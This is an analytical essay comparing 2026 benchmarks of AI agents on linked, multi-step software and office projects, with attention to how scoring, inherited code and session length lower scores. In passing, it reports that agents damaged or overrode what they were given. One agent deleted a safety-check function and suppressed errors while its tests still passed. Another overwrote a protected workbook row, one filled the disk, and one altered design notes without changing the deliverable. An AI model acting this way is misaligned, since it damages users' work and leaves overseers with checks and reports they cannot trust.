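Deng and colleagues tracked individual tests as Opus 4.6 worked through projects in Claude Code. Whenever a passing test began to fail, they recorded its status at every later milestone until it passed again or the run ended, and they called this record an error chain. They distinguished between original faults, failures that later milestones inherited through dependencies, failures caused by unrelated changes, tests that didn't run, and repairs. Inherited failures and tests that didn't run made up a growing share of these events as projects went on.

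Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for the causes by comparing the agent's changes with the developers' solution, the specification and the test results. It sorted the original faults into logic errors (the agent changed the right thing but wrote faulty code), omissions, and unnecessary changes that broke something. Chains that began with a logic error accounted for about 57% of all events. The share of original faults that were logic errors could be quite different, because a fault that lasts for ten milestones contributes more events than one the agent repairs at once.

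Tests that didn't run because of an earlier logic error made up 17% of all events, and failures inherited from such an error made up 12%. A fault can therefore do more harm by stopping later tests from running than by making them give wrong results.

Deng and colleagues describe one error that an agent made while working on Dubbo, a Java framework that lets programs call one another over a network. The agent had to make a component skip a processing step for data streams. It put the check for streams in the code that determines whether the component accepts data, so the component rejected the streams and three existing tests failed. The developers had put the check one step later, after the component accepts the data.

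### Does an old breakage count again?

The score depends heavily on whether an unrepaired breakage counts once or at every later milestone. Suppose an agent breaks 30 tests at its third milestone. At the fourth, it passes all 10 required tests and breaks nothing more. If the harness counts only new breakages, the fourth milestone scores 100%. If it counts every failing test that should pass, precision is 11/41, or 27%, and the score is 42%. The scores for the fifth and sixth milestones would fall in the same way, and part of the drop would come from the scoring method.

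The published definitions suggest, but don't establish, that old breakages count again at later milestones. A test is broken if it passes at the milestone's "start state" and fails because of the agent's changes. The start state appears to be the correct code from the rebuilt history, because Deng and colleagues define the required tests by what happens when the developers' solution is added to that same state. If so, a test that the agent broke at the third milestone counts as broken again at the fourth. But "the agent's changes" could also mean only the changes for the current milestone, in which case the test would not count again.

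The flattening of precision doesn't show whether an agent kept breaking tests either. When broken tests are counted again at every later milestone, an agent that broke many early and none afterwards would still have low precision at each one, and its curve would look much like that of an agent that kept breaking tests.

Repeat counting can't explain the whole drop, though. Recall depends only on the tests for new functionality, and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had an average recall of 56.3% in sequence. Even if it had never broken a test, it could have scored at most 2 × 0.563 / 1.563, or 72%. If this model also scored above 80% on isolated milestones, it lost at least 8 points because it delivered less new functionality. Breakages account for at most the 36 points between 72% and its actual score of 36%. We can't tell how much of that loss comes from repeat counting without knowing how many breakages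 were new at each milestone.

The score also drops sharply when even a small share of the existing tests fail, because they far outnumber the new ones. On a milestone with the average number of each, an agent that passes all 17 required tests but fails 1% of the 6,218 others gets 37%, about the same as the best overall results, so a program with a low score may still do most of what it did before.

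The share of fully resolved milestones is even more sensitive. An agent might break one test at the second of 12 milestones, never repair it, and do everything else perfectly. If old breakages count again at each later milestone, that agent will fully resolve only the first milestone.

Repeat counting makes sense for a company that releases the software after every milestone, since its customers meet the same bug each time, but it is a poor way to judge how well the agent did the later task. The harness copies the code at every submission, so rescoring those copies and counting each breakage only where it first appears would show how much repeat counting affects the scores.

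### Specifications written by a model

Bug reports and developers' notes are often too incomplete or out of date to serve as instructions, so Deng and colleagues had an LLM agent write each specification from the developers' solution and align it with the required tests. Human annotators then revised 71% of the specifications, most often to remove hints about the solution or the tests.

The annotators also had a strong coding agent try each milestone in isolation, looked at the tests it failed, and added any information it could not have worked out for itself. After several rounds, leading models typically reached 80% to 90%. These high isolated scores are partly a result of the added information. They show that agents can do the milestones when they start from correct code, but not how often they would succeed on ordinary instructions without these additions.

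This refinement probably didn't create the gap between the conditions. The first round changed scores by about 5 percentage points and the second by at most 2. The annotators also ran whole sequences to look for missing information, so they did not adapt the specifications only to isolated tasks.

The two conditions may still differ in how well the later specifications and tests fit the code the agent is working in. They fit the developers' code, which the agent is given in the isolated condition. In sequence, the agent may have chosen a different design at an earlier milestone, one that works but fails a later test. The annotators' trial runs should have caught some of these mismatches, but it is hard to know how many. Any that remain would make the agent's code look worse than it is.

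Tests can also pass when an agent has damaged the code. In the command-line shell Nushell, an agent had to make the program report an error when someone used a loop command outside a loop. The agent deleted the function that checks for loops and suppressed the error throughout much of the program. The tests still passed because another part of the program caught the misplaced command, but any later change that relied on the deleted function would run into problems. Thin test suites would miss more of this damage, and Deng and colleagues had to exclude projects with such suites because they can't score them reliably.

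### Well-known projects with many links

All seven projects are public and popular, so the models may have been trained on the developers' solutions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the large differences between leading models suggest a limited effect on their ranking. That argument isn't very strong, because models may differ in how much of the projects they have memorized. Contamination could also widen the gap between the two conditions, because a memorized solution fits the original code but may not fit code that the agent has already changed in its own way.

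DeepCommit also tends to select changes that depend on each other. For scikit-learn, Deng and colleagues compared its graph with one a person made for the same release. The person's graph covered 373 commits, and DeepCommit's covered 201 of them, leaving out 39% of the small independent bug fixes. DeepCommit classed 8 of its 14 dependencies as strong, meaning that the later milestone fails to build or fails its tests without the earlier one. The person classed 2 of 19 as strong. Scores also fell furthest on scikit-learn, so they might fall less on routine maintenance with more independent fixes.

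### Newer models, and the two things that changed at once

The newest models in the paper date from early 2026, when scores in sequence were rising quickly. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet rose from 15.2% to 29.6% and Opus from 25.9% to 36.3%. Scores on isolated tasks have since come close to the maximum on some benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 separate repairs to real projects, Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 98% on repairs that take a person less than 15 minutes and 90% on those that take one to four hours. These figures don't measure how Opus 5 would do on a sequence of milestones, and the 38.03% record shouldn't be taken as the limit of current agents.

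The comparison also doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the inherited code. An agent working in sequence builds on its own code, but it also has a much longer session behind it, and its scaffold repeatedly summarises or deletes parts of the history to make room. Between roughly a tenth and half of the way through a project, agents typically took about 17% fewer turns on a milestone than they did in isolation, apparently because they already knew the codebase. Later on, they needed more turns, which Deng and colleagues attribute to debugging. Either faulty code or the loss of important details from the history would explain this increase. Swapping in correct code without restarting the session would distinguish between the two explanations.

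## What happens when the inherited work is replaced

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how far earlier work causes later failures by replacing the code that agents inherited and keeping the next task the same. They gave coding agents the same bugs to fix and features to add in two versions of the code, one written by people and one partly rewritten by an agent. The agents succeeded about five percentage points less often on the rewritten version, although it had passed its tests. This is good evidence that inherited code can cause later failures, but the loss is far smaller than SWE-Milestone's drop from above 80% to 38%.

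### The same task on human and agent code

Patel and colleagues took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and split each into two steps. For the first step, they deleted the bodies of a few functions (3.5 on average) but kept the names and parameters. An LLM described what the missing code should do, and an agent rewrote it. In the second step, the agent worked on the benchmark's original issue, starting from either the rewritten code or the developers' version. The agent produced each patch in a separate run, so a long session can't explain any difference in results.

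They kept a task only if the rewritten code passed every test that the developers' code passed and still failed the tests for the second step. The two starting points were therefore equally good by the usual standard of a coding benchmark.

Four models ran in the same scaffold, SWE-Agent. On the 406 tasks that all four had in common, their success rates on the second step work out as follows:

| Model | On human code | On agent code | Difference (points) |
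|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | 47.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 46.1% | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 52.2% | 42.6% | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53.4% | 47.3% | −6.2 |

GLM 4.7 had the largest drop on any one benchmark, 13.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer edits across several files. The average success rate across the models fell by 8.2 points on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), 6.3 on new features and 4.1 on bug fixes.

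Each model tried each task only once per condition, so some of the differences are due to chance. Across all the tasks that each model could attempt, the two runs had different outcomes in 454 of about 2,560 pairs. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 64.3% of those 454 pairs, and only on the agent's code in the other 35.7%. Overall, the success rate was 5.1 percentage points lower on the agent's code, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.5 to 6.7 if the pairs are independent. The true interval is somewhat wider because the models attempted many of the same tasks. GPT-5 shows no overall loss, and all four models are older than today's leading ones, so the average may not hold for a current agent.

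### Differences that the tests missed

To find out what was wrong with the agents' code, Patel and colleagues looked for features that predicted which of the two runs succeeded. Standard measures of the inherited code's complexity and length did not predict this. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function handles invalid input or errors. For example, the developers' function might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version fills in a blank and continues. The existing tests pass either way, but a later change may depend on that error. Among pairs with different outcomes, the odds that the successful run was the one on human code were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such a change (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92).

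Even so, all the features together predicted the outcomes only weakly. Patel and colleagues also had an LLM examine 262 cases in which a model failed when it started from agent code but succeeded when it started from human code. In all of these cases, the two starting versions differed in more than style. The difference was still fully present in the final code in 86% of cases, but the LLM traced the failing test to it in only 21%. It judged 74% of the failures to be unrelated to the difference. Human reviewers checked a sample of the labels for how the code differed, but the 21% figure relies on the LLM's judgement alone.

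Passing the tests is therefore not enough to show that work is finished if someone will build on it. A benchmark that scores the patch and then resets the environment will miss any problems the patch causes in the next task.

However, some of the human code's advantage may arise because the later tests and any memorised solution fit the developers' code, as in SWE-Milestone. An agent's version could therefore be just as sound and still lead to worse results.

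### Supplying the correct requirements

Agents can also inherit confusing instructions, because in a long project a client's wishes are scattered over months of messages and some replace earlier ones. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Take It From Here*, tested whether agents could take over such projects, using 37 client requests from seven projects: 22 for software and websites, nine for circuit boards, four for Word templates and two for security reports. The agent received the earlier messages (187 on average), the new request and the project files, and had 30 minutes to make the change.

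A delivery was complete if it passed three checks: the project built or opened properly, the requested change worked, and certain earlier requirements still held. Wang and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold. Four were OpenAI models in Codex (the Astra and Sol versions of GPT-6, and the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6), and the other two were Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code. The researchers then changed what the agents were told while keeping the project files and the checks the same.

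| What the agent received | Project builds | Earlier requirements hold | Requested change works | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full message history | 58.56% | 51.35% | 6.31% | 4.95% |
| Only the relevant messages | 47.30% | 40.54% | 3.15% | 2.70% |
| Correct requirements before the request | 60.36% | 54.05% | 4.95% | 4.50% |
| Correct requirements after the request | 96.40% | 90.99% | 9.01% | 8.11% |

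In the last row, the agents had a correct list of what the finished project should do, so they no longer had to work out anything from the history. The number of complete deliveries rose only from 11 to 18 out of 222, which suggests that confusion about the requirements was not the main cause of failure.

A separate test on 312 requests confirmed the confusion, as none of the models ever produced a fully correct list of updated requirements. When a client asked to move a battery connector, Opus 5.5 first listed the board's eight mounting holes correctly, then left them out of the updated list in the same answer. But correcting such mistakes was not enough to get the work done.

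The high figures for building and for earlier requirements are weak evidence of skill, because the projects already passed both checks when the agents started. An agent that changed nothing would score 100% on each. In one run with the correct requirements, GPT-5.6 Sol updated the design notes to put the battery connector on the back of the board, but delivered a circuit-board file identical to the original.

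It is also unclear how many of the remaining failures are the agents' fault. Wang and colleagues checked that the untouched projects failed the tests for the requested changes, but they don't describe checking that correct solutions would pass. Sonnet 5 passed none of these tests under any of the four conditions, which could mean that it is poor at this work or that some tests are too strict. In 86 of the 222 runs in the third row, the models asked for clarification instead of starting work, and these runs counted as failures.

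These results limit how much failure can be blamed on inherited confusion, but they can't measure how much harm inherited errors do, because all the projects worked at the start and the same work wasn't also tested as a fresh, self-contained task.

A record of earlier work can still help an agent, even when the files it inherits are the same either way. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent partway through software repairs and had another agent take over the half-finished files, with or without an account of what the first had done. With the full log, three small open models solved 6 to 15 percentage points more of the tasks than with no account, and needed less than half as many steps at the median. Shorter notes also saved steps, but for two of the models they raised the success rate by only 1 to 5 points.

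### Code that gets messier with every change

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents build a program from scratch and then extend it several times. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, and later has to add support for other languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it in later stages. Each stage starts a new session that keeps the files but not the conversation.

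Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of mess. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up with every "if" or loop. For each function,

Mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and four functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 25 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

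Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. On average, the agents' code had an erosion of 0.68 and a verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human-led Python projects. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. The growth comparison is rough because a step was a new set of features for the agents but a sampled commit for the human projects.

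As the programs grew, the share of stages at which agents passed all the core-function tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. GPT-5.5 did best overall, but passed every test at only 14.8% of stages. Those tests include all the ones from earlier stages, so an unfixed fault counts again at each later stage. Without those earlier tests, it passed at 28.1% of stages.

The evidence that the mess caused the failures is weak. Erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018) and only a small correlation with the next stage's cost (0.167). The length of the program predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for cost.

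Orlanski and colleagues also told agents to avoid messy code. For GPT-5.5, this cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages solved, excluding tests from earlier stages, fell from 28.1% to 24.0%. For GPT-5.4, erosion fell from 0.51 to 0.28 and the share solved rose from 23.5% to 25.5%. The extra instructions may have distracted the agents, and cleaner code might help more in a longer project, since these problems have only three to eight stages. Still, if mess were the main reason for the decline, one would expect a clearer benefit. Patel and colleagues' finding that complexity and length did not predict later failure also suggests that mess is not the main reason.

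The later stages may simply be harder. To test this, someone would have to give agents a correct program at, say, the fourth stage and see whether they did better. Orlanski and colleagues chose not to replace the agents' code because they wanted to follow the effects of early decisions through to the end.

### When the next requirement depends on the code

The experiments described so far all fix the next request in advance. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes it depend on the state of the code. Each of its 100 tasks pairs an old version of a Python project with a later one, on average 233 days apart. An architect agent looks at which of the later version's tests the current code fails and writes up to five requirements, which a programmer agent tries to meet. Then the tests run again and the architect writes new requirements, for up to 20 rounds.

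This gives agents a chance to repair what they break, which SWE-Milestone's fixed queue does not. If the programmer breaks something that the later version needs, the failing test appears in the next round's list, and the architect can ask for a fix.

Chen and colleagues score the code after every round. Suppose the old version passes 100 tests and the later one 150. Code that passes 130 has closed 30 of the 50 missing tests and scores 0.6. Code that passes only 80 has lost 20 of the original 100 and scores −0.2. The overall EvoScore is a weighted average,

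EvoScore = Σ γⁱ aᵢ / Σ γⁱ

where aᵢ is the score after round i and a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. An agent that scores 0.2 and then 0.6 has the same plain average as one that scores 0.6 and then 0.2. With γ = 2, the first gets 0.47 and the second 0.33. The choice affects the ranking: GPT, MiniMax and DeepSeek models fall as later rounds count for more, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rise.

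Even with this feedback, most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a passing test, and only two Claude Opus models managed more than half. This was partly because neither agent was allowed to run the tests itself. There was no clear trend over time, as breakages became more frequent in later rounds for only 12 of the 20 models.

The design is closer to how teams work, but it makes it harder to tell what caused a result. Two programmers who write different code in the first round will face different requirements in the second, so their later scores are for different tasks. The same model normally writes both the requirements and the code, and a failed round may be due to a poor requirement as much as to poor code. Chen and colleagues never replace the inherited code, so they can't say how much of the difficulty comes from it.

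### How much carried errors explain

Of these experiments, only Patel and colleagues' measures the harm done by inherited code, which was about five points after one earlier step that changed a few functions. They removed every case where that step failed its tests, so the figure leaves out the most obvious carried errors. An agent in SWE-Milestone can build on code that is already failing for as many as 23 milestones, so its losses from carried errors could be much larger. Multiplying five points by the number of milestones would not give a usable estimate, because agents repair some faults and make others worse.

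Most of the 40-odd points between SWE-Milestone's two headline scores therefore remain unexplained. Faulty code, long sessions and the scoring method may each account for much of the difference. In *SlopCodeBench*, success fell even though each stage began a new session, which suggests that a decline doesn't require a long conversation, but harder stages could have produced the same pattern. The failures that remained in *Take It From Here* after the agents had the correct requirements can't be counted as part of the gap, because the agents might have failed just as often if each request had been a separate task.

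## Everyday projects and office computer work

Everyday computer work rarely leaves a public record that testers could use to rebuild a correct starting point for each step. In *HandsOffBench*, Chua (2026) nevertheless scored some steps of everyday projects twice by the same criteria, once alone and once within the whole project. Agents did "substantially worse" within the projects. The best score on the desktop benchmark OSWorld was 83.5%, compared with 20.6% on its successor, OSWorld 2.0. That drop is much weaker evidence about linked tasks, because the tasks changed in several ways at once.

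### Subtasks alone and inside a project

HandsOffBench has 32 projects, collected from people with diverse backgrounds. The agent works in a simulated world of 70 web applications and 194 services that keep their state. Each project has several subtasks, and later ones depend on decisions, calculated values or files from earlier ones. A run can take thousands of steps. At the end, scripts and rubric-based verifiers check the applications and the agent's files against an average of 195 criteria per project.

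Suppose an agent is planning a family reunion. It has to pick a weekend from the relatives' calendars, work out each household's share of the cost, and write the invitation. If it picks a weekend when the grandmother is away, it will book the wrong nights and put the wrong date on the invitation. An agent that only had to write the invitation would be given a suitable weekend.

The best model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal scaffold and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and scaffold completed a whole project, but that was likely given the subtask figures. If each project had only five subtasks and the agent had an independent 38.5% chance of completing each one, it would complete fewer than 1% of projects, and most likely none of the 32.

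The low subtask scores alone don't show that linking does harm, since the subtasks may simply be difficult. But the isolated runs used the same subtasks and criteria, so neither harder tasks nor stricter scoring can explain why agents did worse inside the projects. Multiplying success rates can't explain it either, because that doesn't lower the average score per subtask. The phrase "substantially worse" gives the direction of the effect but not a size to compare with the drop in SWE-Milestone.

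Chua's stated purpose was to isolate the effect of the "execution horizon", the length of the run. But if the isolated subtasks start from correct earlier work, the drop reflects both the length of the run and the agent's own mistakes, as it does in SWE-Milestone. To measure length alone, the tester would have to give the isolated agent the same flawed calendar choice and cost table it produced in the project.

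Subtasks that need little from earlier steps are the easiest to test alone, but they are also the least affected by earlier mistakes. Testing only such subtasks would therefore understate how much linking tasks lowers performance.

The same criteria can also catch different mistakes in linked and isolated subtasks. If the evaluation harness checks a project only when the agent has finished everything, an agent that books the right hotel and later cancels it by accident will fail the booking subtask. When the booking is tested in isolation, no later step can undo it. This is a real drawback of linked work, but it lowers the score of the booking subtask even though the agent made the mistake later.

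### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld* has 369 tasks in real web and desktop applications, and its harness scores each one by running checks on the result. According to systems-analysis.ru, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks when the benchmark appeared in 2024, while people completed 72.36%. The site also describes OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 revision that corrected tasks and scoring scripts. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the revised version.

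That month XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, released *OSWorld 2.0*, a separate set of 108 longer workflows. About 90% of them came from a small group of trained annotators, who drew on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. The lab runs its own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so that it can control what they contain and inspect them afterwards. In some workflows, new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information.

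| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 369 | 108 |
| Median time for a person | about 2 minutes | about 1.6 hours |
| Agent's steps per task | about 30 | 318 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Applications and services per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Scoring | pass or fail | about 27 checkpoints |
| Opus 4.8's score, June 2026 | 83.5% | 20.6% |

The 318-step figure depends on the one agent measured as well as on the tasks. GPT-5.5 made about 150 tool calls per workflow, and Opus 4.8 made about 480 when it could send several calls at once.

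Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the workflows, or about 22. Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. The two Opus models differ by less than three workflows, too few to say which is better.

### A purchase order whose rules change

One workflow shows how a later step can depend on an earlier choice. The agent must review purchase requests in a team chat, decide which meet the company's rules, and add the approved purchases to a workbook that contains a protected row. While it reads one request, a new message overrides a rule it has already read. A later correction changes the budget and vendor restrictions again.

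The rows in the workbook depend on the approvals, which depend on the current rules. If the budget changes after an agent has approved a purchase, the agent has to recheck that approval as well as apply the new budget to the remaining requests. If the purchase no longer qualifies, the agent has to remove it from the workbook. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents often failed to do this once an early decision had become part of their plan.

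GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both failed this workflow. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying XML directly and overwrote the protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one of the approvals.

XLANG Lab also categorized the agents' actions and found that recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of their activity. This is consistent with agents that rarely go back, but it doesn't establish that more checking would have prevented the failures. This analysis used one run per model, and the lab treats the patterns as descriptive.

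Some damage can affect work beyond the workflow in which it happens. In an audio-mixing task, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. On a real computer, the next job would have had no room to save a file. OSWorld 2.0 prepares a fresh workspace for every workflow, so such damage doesn't affect later workflows in the benchmark. However, the lab added separate checks for these side effects to some tasks.

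### Four differences at once

Several differences between OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 could contribute to the drop from 83.5% to 20.6%. The workflows in OSWorld 2.0 are longer, require different skills, and require an agent to get more things right, and conditions change in some of them. Because these workflows are not made from OSWorld's tasks, the drop does not isolate the effect of connecting short tasks into long ones. The published figures limit how much some of these differences can explain.

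Changing conditions can explain only a small part of the drop. New information arrives during 10 of the 108 workflows, the screen keeps changing in 6, and the agent has to ask the user questions in 6. Even if these groups didn't overlap and Opus 4.8 failed all 22 workflows, it would have completed only about 26% of the other 86.

Strict scoring could account for much more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, explains that a workflow counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete a quarter of its workflows. Opus 4.8 reached 54.8% on the partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed.

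But the partial score of 54.8% isn't directly comparable with OSWorld's 83.5% either, because OSWorld gives no credit for half-finished tasks. Its score would probably be higher if it did. The choice of measure also affects how the models compare. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have almost the same partial score (49.5% and 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 completed about six more workflows.

The individual skills are also difficult. In one workflow, the agent has to read an engineering drawing and rebuild a support bracket in FreeCAD, a program for designing mechanical parts. Agents produced brackets that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. An agent that can't do this will fail however well it keeps track of a long job. Visual and spatial precision matters in 45 of the 108 workflows, and 30 involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models.

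Length is the hardest to assess because its effect depends on how failures build up over time. A rough check is to treat every task as having the median length for its benchmark. If an agent completes 83.5% of two-minute tasks and its chance of failing in each minute stays constant, it will complete about 0.02% of 96-minute tasks. If its failure rate instead falls during a task as Ord typically estimated for AI models (k = 0.6), it will complete about 16%. That is not far from the actual 20.6%, so length alone could explain the whole drop.

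That estimate uses a curve fitted to METR's software tasks, though, and *OSWorld 2.0* gives reasons to doubt that the curve applies to office computer work. Agents did do worse on longer workflows. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of those that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But agents also struggled with many workflows that people finish quickly. Of those that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents (an average partial score below 0.3) and only 11% were easy (a score above 0.7).

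These short workflows don't separate length from difficulty, because even a half-hour workflow is about 15 times as long as the median OSWorld task. A long workflow also doesn't necessarily contain linked tasks, since someone could spend an hour and a half on a single drawing without using the result of any earlier task.

### Making the comparison a matched one

A tester could use the purchase order to directly measure the effect of linking. In the isolated condition, the agent would receive the correct list of approved purchases and only have to add them to the workbook. In the linked condition, it would first have to draw up the list itself from the chat. The tester would score the workbook against the same checkpoints in both conditions.

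If GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected row in both conditions, the problem would be how it edits workbooks, not the linking. Opus 4.7 couldn't make its mistake in the isolated condition, because the list would already include the approval it missed. If it did the isolated step correctly, the workbook's lower score in the full workflow would come from an error carried over from an earlier step.

The tester could also isolate the effect of a long session by letting the agent go through the whole chat and then swapping in the correct list.

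The chains that Siu and colleagues built from OSWorld tasks allow a more closely matched comparison because they keep the original instructions and scoring scripts. GPT-5.5 completed 63% of the individual tasks when it received the tasks of a chain one at a time. Leading agents, including GPT-5.5, score 79% to 83% on OSWorld as a whole, so chaining appears to lower scores by at least 16 percentage points.

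But the chains use only 189 of the 361 eligible tasks, and those may be harder than the rest. An agent that scores 79% fails about 76 of the 361. If all 76 were among the 189, it would complete only 60% of those 189 even if it did each one alone. Task selection could therefore, in principle, account for all 16 points, though it is unlikely that every failure would be among the 189, and the selection rules weren't designed to pick hard tasks. Some tasks also appear in several chains and therefore count more than once. Running GPT-5.5 on the 189 tasks separately, and weighting each by how often it appears in the chains, would remove this uncertainty at little cost.

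### Scores since the launch

Reported scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly. In late August 2026, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported scores of 73% for Sai, an agent made by Simular, and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross interprets the 73% as the share of tasks that Sai could handle without human help, which would be more than three times the best completion rate at launch in June. But the benchmark's leaderboard publishes partial scores as well as completion rates, and if 73% is a partial score, it should be compared with the best partial score at launch, 54.8%.

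Later entries may also differ from the June ones in more than the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that lets an agent run shell commands directly, whereas the main official tests typically allow it to act only through the screen. The two sets of runs also used different models to play the simulated user and to judge the results that scripts can't check, which make up about 12% of the total score. The official runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles, while the *LongHorizon-Harness* runs used Qwen 3.7-Plus, the same model that did the work. A model may judge its own work too generously, although the small share of the score it judges limits the effect.

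None of these newer scores comes with a matched test of the same steps done alone. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on real office work at Epoch AI, which also lacks this comparison. None of the six met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two leading models of November 2026, which rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. The result doesn't show whether the models would have met the standard if each step had started from someone else's correct work.

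## Professional projects judged step by step and as a whole

A professional project usually gives the client a set of files that have to work together. In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out 11 such projects and scored the work both at each step and as a finished package. All seven agents scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower out of 100 on the package than on the steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that ability on individual tasks "does not simply compose into delivery". The gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the two scores use different criteria and the agents never did any of the steps in isolation.

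### Projects that change along the way

Thirteen experts, including lawyers and investment bankers, supplied records, finished work and client feedback from real projects that had lasted weeks or months. With their help, Liu and colleagues rebuilt each project as a series of 6 to 21 subtasks, 150 in all. Four projects are in finance, two are in medicine, and the others are in law, auditing, business strategy, interior design and data delivery.

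In one project, the agent helps a digital infrastructure business refinance its debt. It first examines the company's finances, permits, physical assets and taxes. It then proposes loan terms, builds a financial model, answers lenders' questions and prepares documents for signing. If the agent revises the loan terms in the seventh subtask but leaves an old term in the model in the eighth, the scenarios it calculates in the ninth will also be wrong. A permit problem it finds in the second subtask must still appear in the signing documents, unless someone has resolved it.

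The agent works in one continuous session and keeps its files throughout. The evaluation harness saves a copy of every submission for scoring but never replaces the agent's files with correct ones. Of the 661 input files, 64% arrive after the project has started. Simulated clients and reviewers comment on what the agent submitted, so two agents may have to answer different questions.

### The two scores

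For the step score, a judge model checks each submission against that subtask's criteria, using only the information available at the time. A project's step score is the average of its subtask scores.

The final score covers the versions that the agent hands over at the end, and combines three kinds of check:

- The quality of each file. The judge applies 1,150 of the 3,828 step criteria again, this time to the final versions.
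- Agreement between files, such as whether a report and a workbook use the same totals (313 criteria).
- Fitness for handover, such as whether every required file is there and the recipient can tell what remains to be done (172 criteria).

Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 10, and some deduct points when the agent makes a specified mistake. The score is

Final = 100 × (weights earned − weights deducted) / total positive weight

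with a minimum of 0. Suppose a package has three criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points and a possible deduction of 5. An agent that meets the first two and makes the mistake gets (16 − 5)/20, or 55. Certain fatal faults set the whole score to zero.

| Model | Step score | Final score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 | 12.8 |
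| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 | 15.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 | 17.7 |

Average step scores could be high even when many submissions fell short. Opus 5 scored at least 90 on half of its 150 subtasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 36%, and none of the others did so on more than 26.7%.

### Eleven projects, very different gaps

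The final score was lower than the step score in 69 of the 77 project runs. These runs provide less evidence than 77 separate trials would, because all seven agents did the same 11 projects, once each. The gap varied widely by project. Averaged over the agents, the final score was 31 points lower than the step score in the strategy project, but about 3 points higher in a project on stock-index futures. The futures project also accounted for four of the eight runs in which the final score was not lower.

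Three of the 11 projects (strategy, interior design and financial due diligence) account for about half of the overall gap. The average gap is 14.8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 21 if the projects are treated as a random sample of such work. Because they are not a random sample, the gap for other professional projects is even less certain than this interval suggests.

The set is so small that a single fatal fault can also noticeably widen a model's overall gap. Kimi K3 got zero for its refinancing package, and GLM 5.2 got zero for its drug-safety report. If each package had matched its step score, Kimi's overall gap would have been 7.2 points instead of 11.3, and GLM's would have been 13.9 instead of 18.5.

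The scores are already somewhat out of date as a measure of what agents can do. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 model configurations long tasks in healthcare and finance. Claude Opus 5.5 met every criterion in 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts. Opus 5, the best model in *DeliverBench*, did so in 8.4% and 11.3%.

### A correction that stopped at the note

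The due-diligence project shows how a package can fail even though the agent has taken in the right information. The agent prepares a report, a workbook and several schedules for an investor who wants to know whether a manufacturing group's finances are sound. Partway through, feedback corrects a payment due in 2026 from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million.

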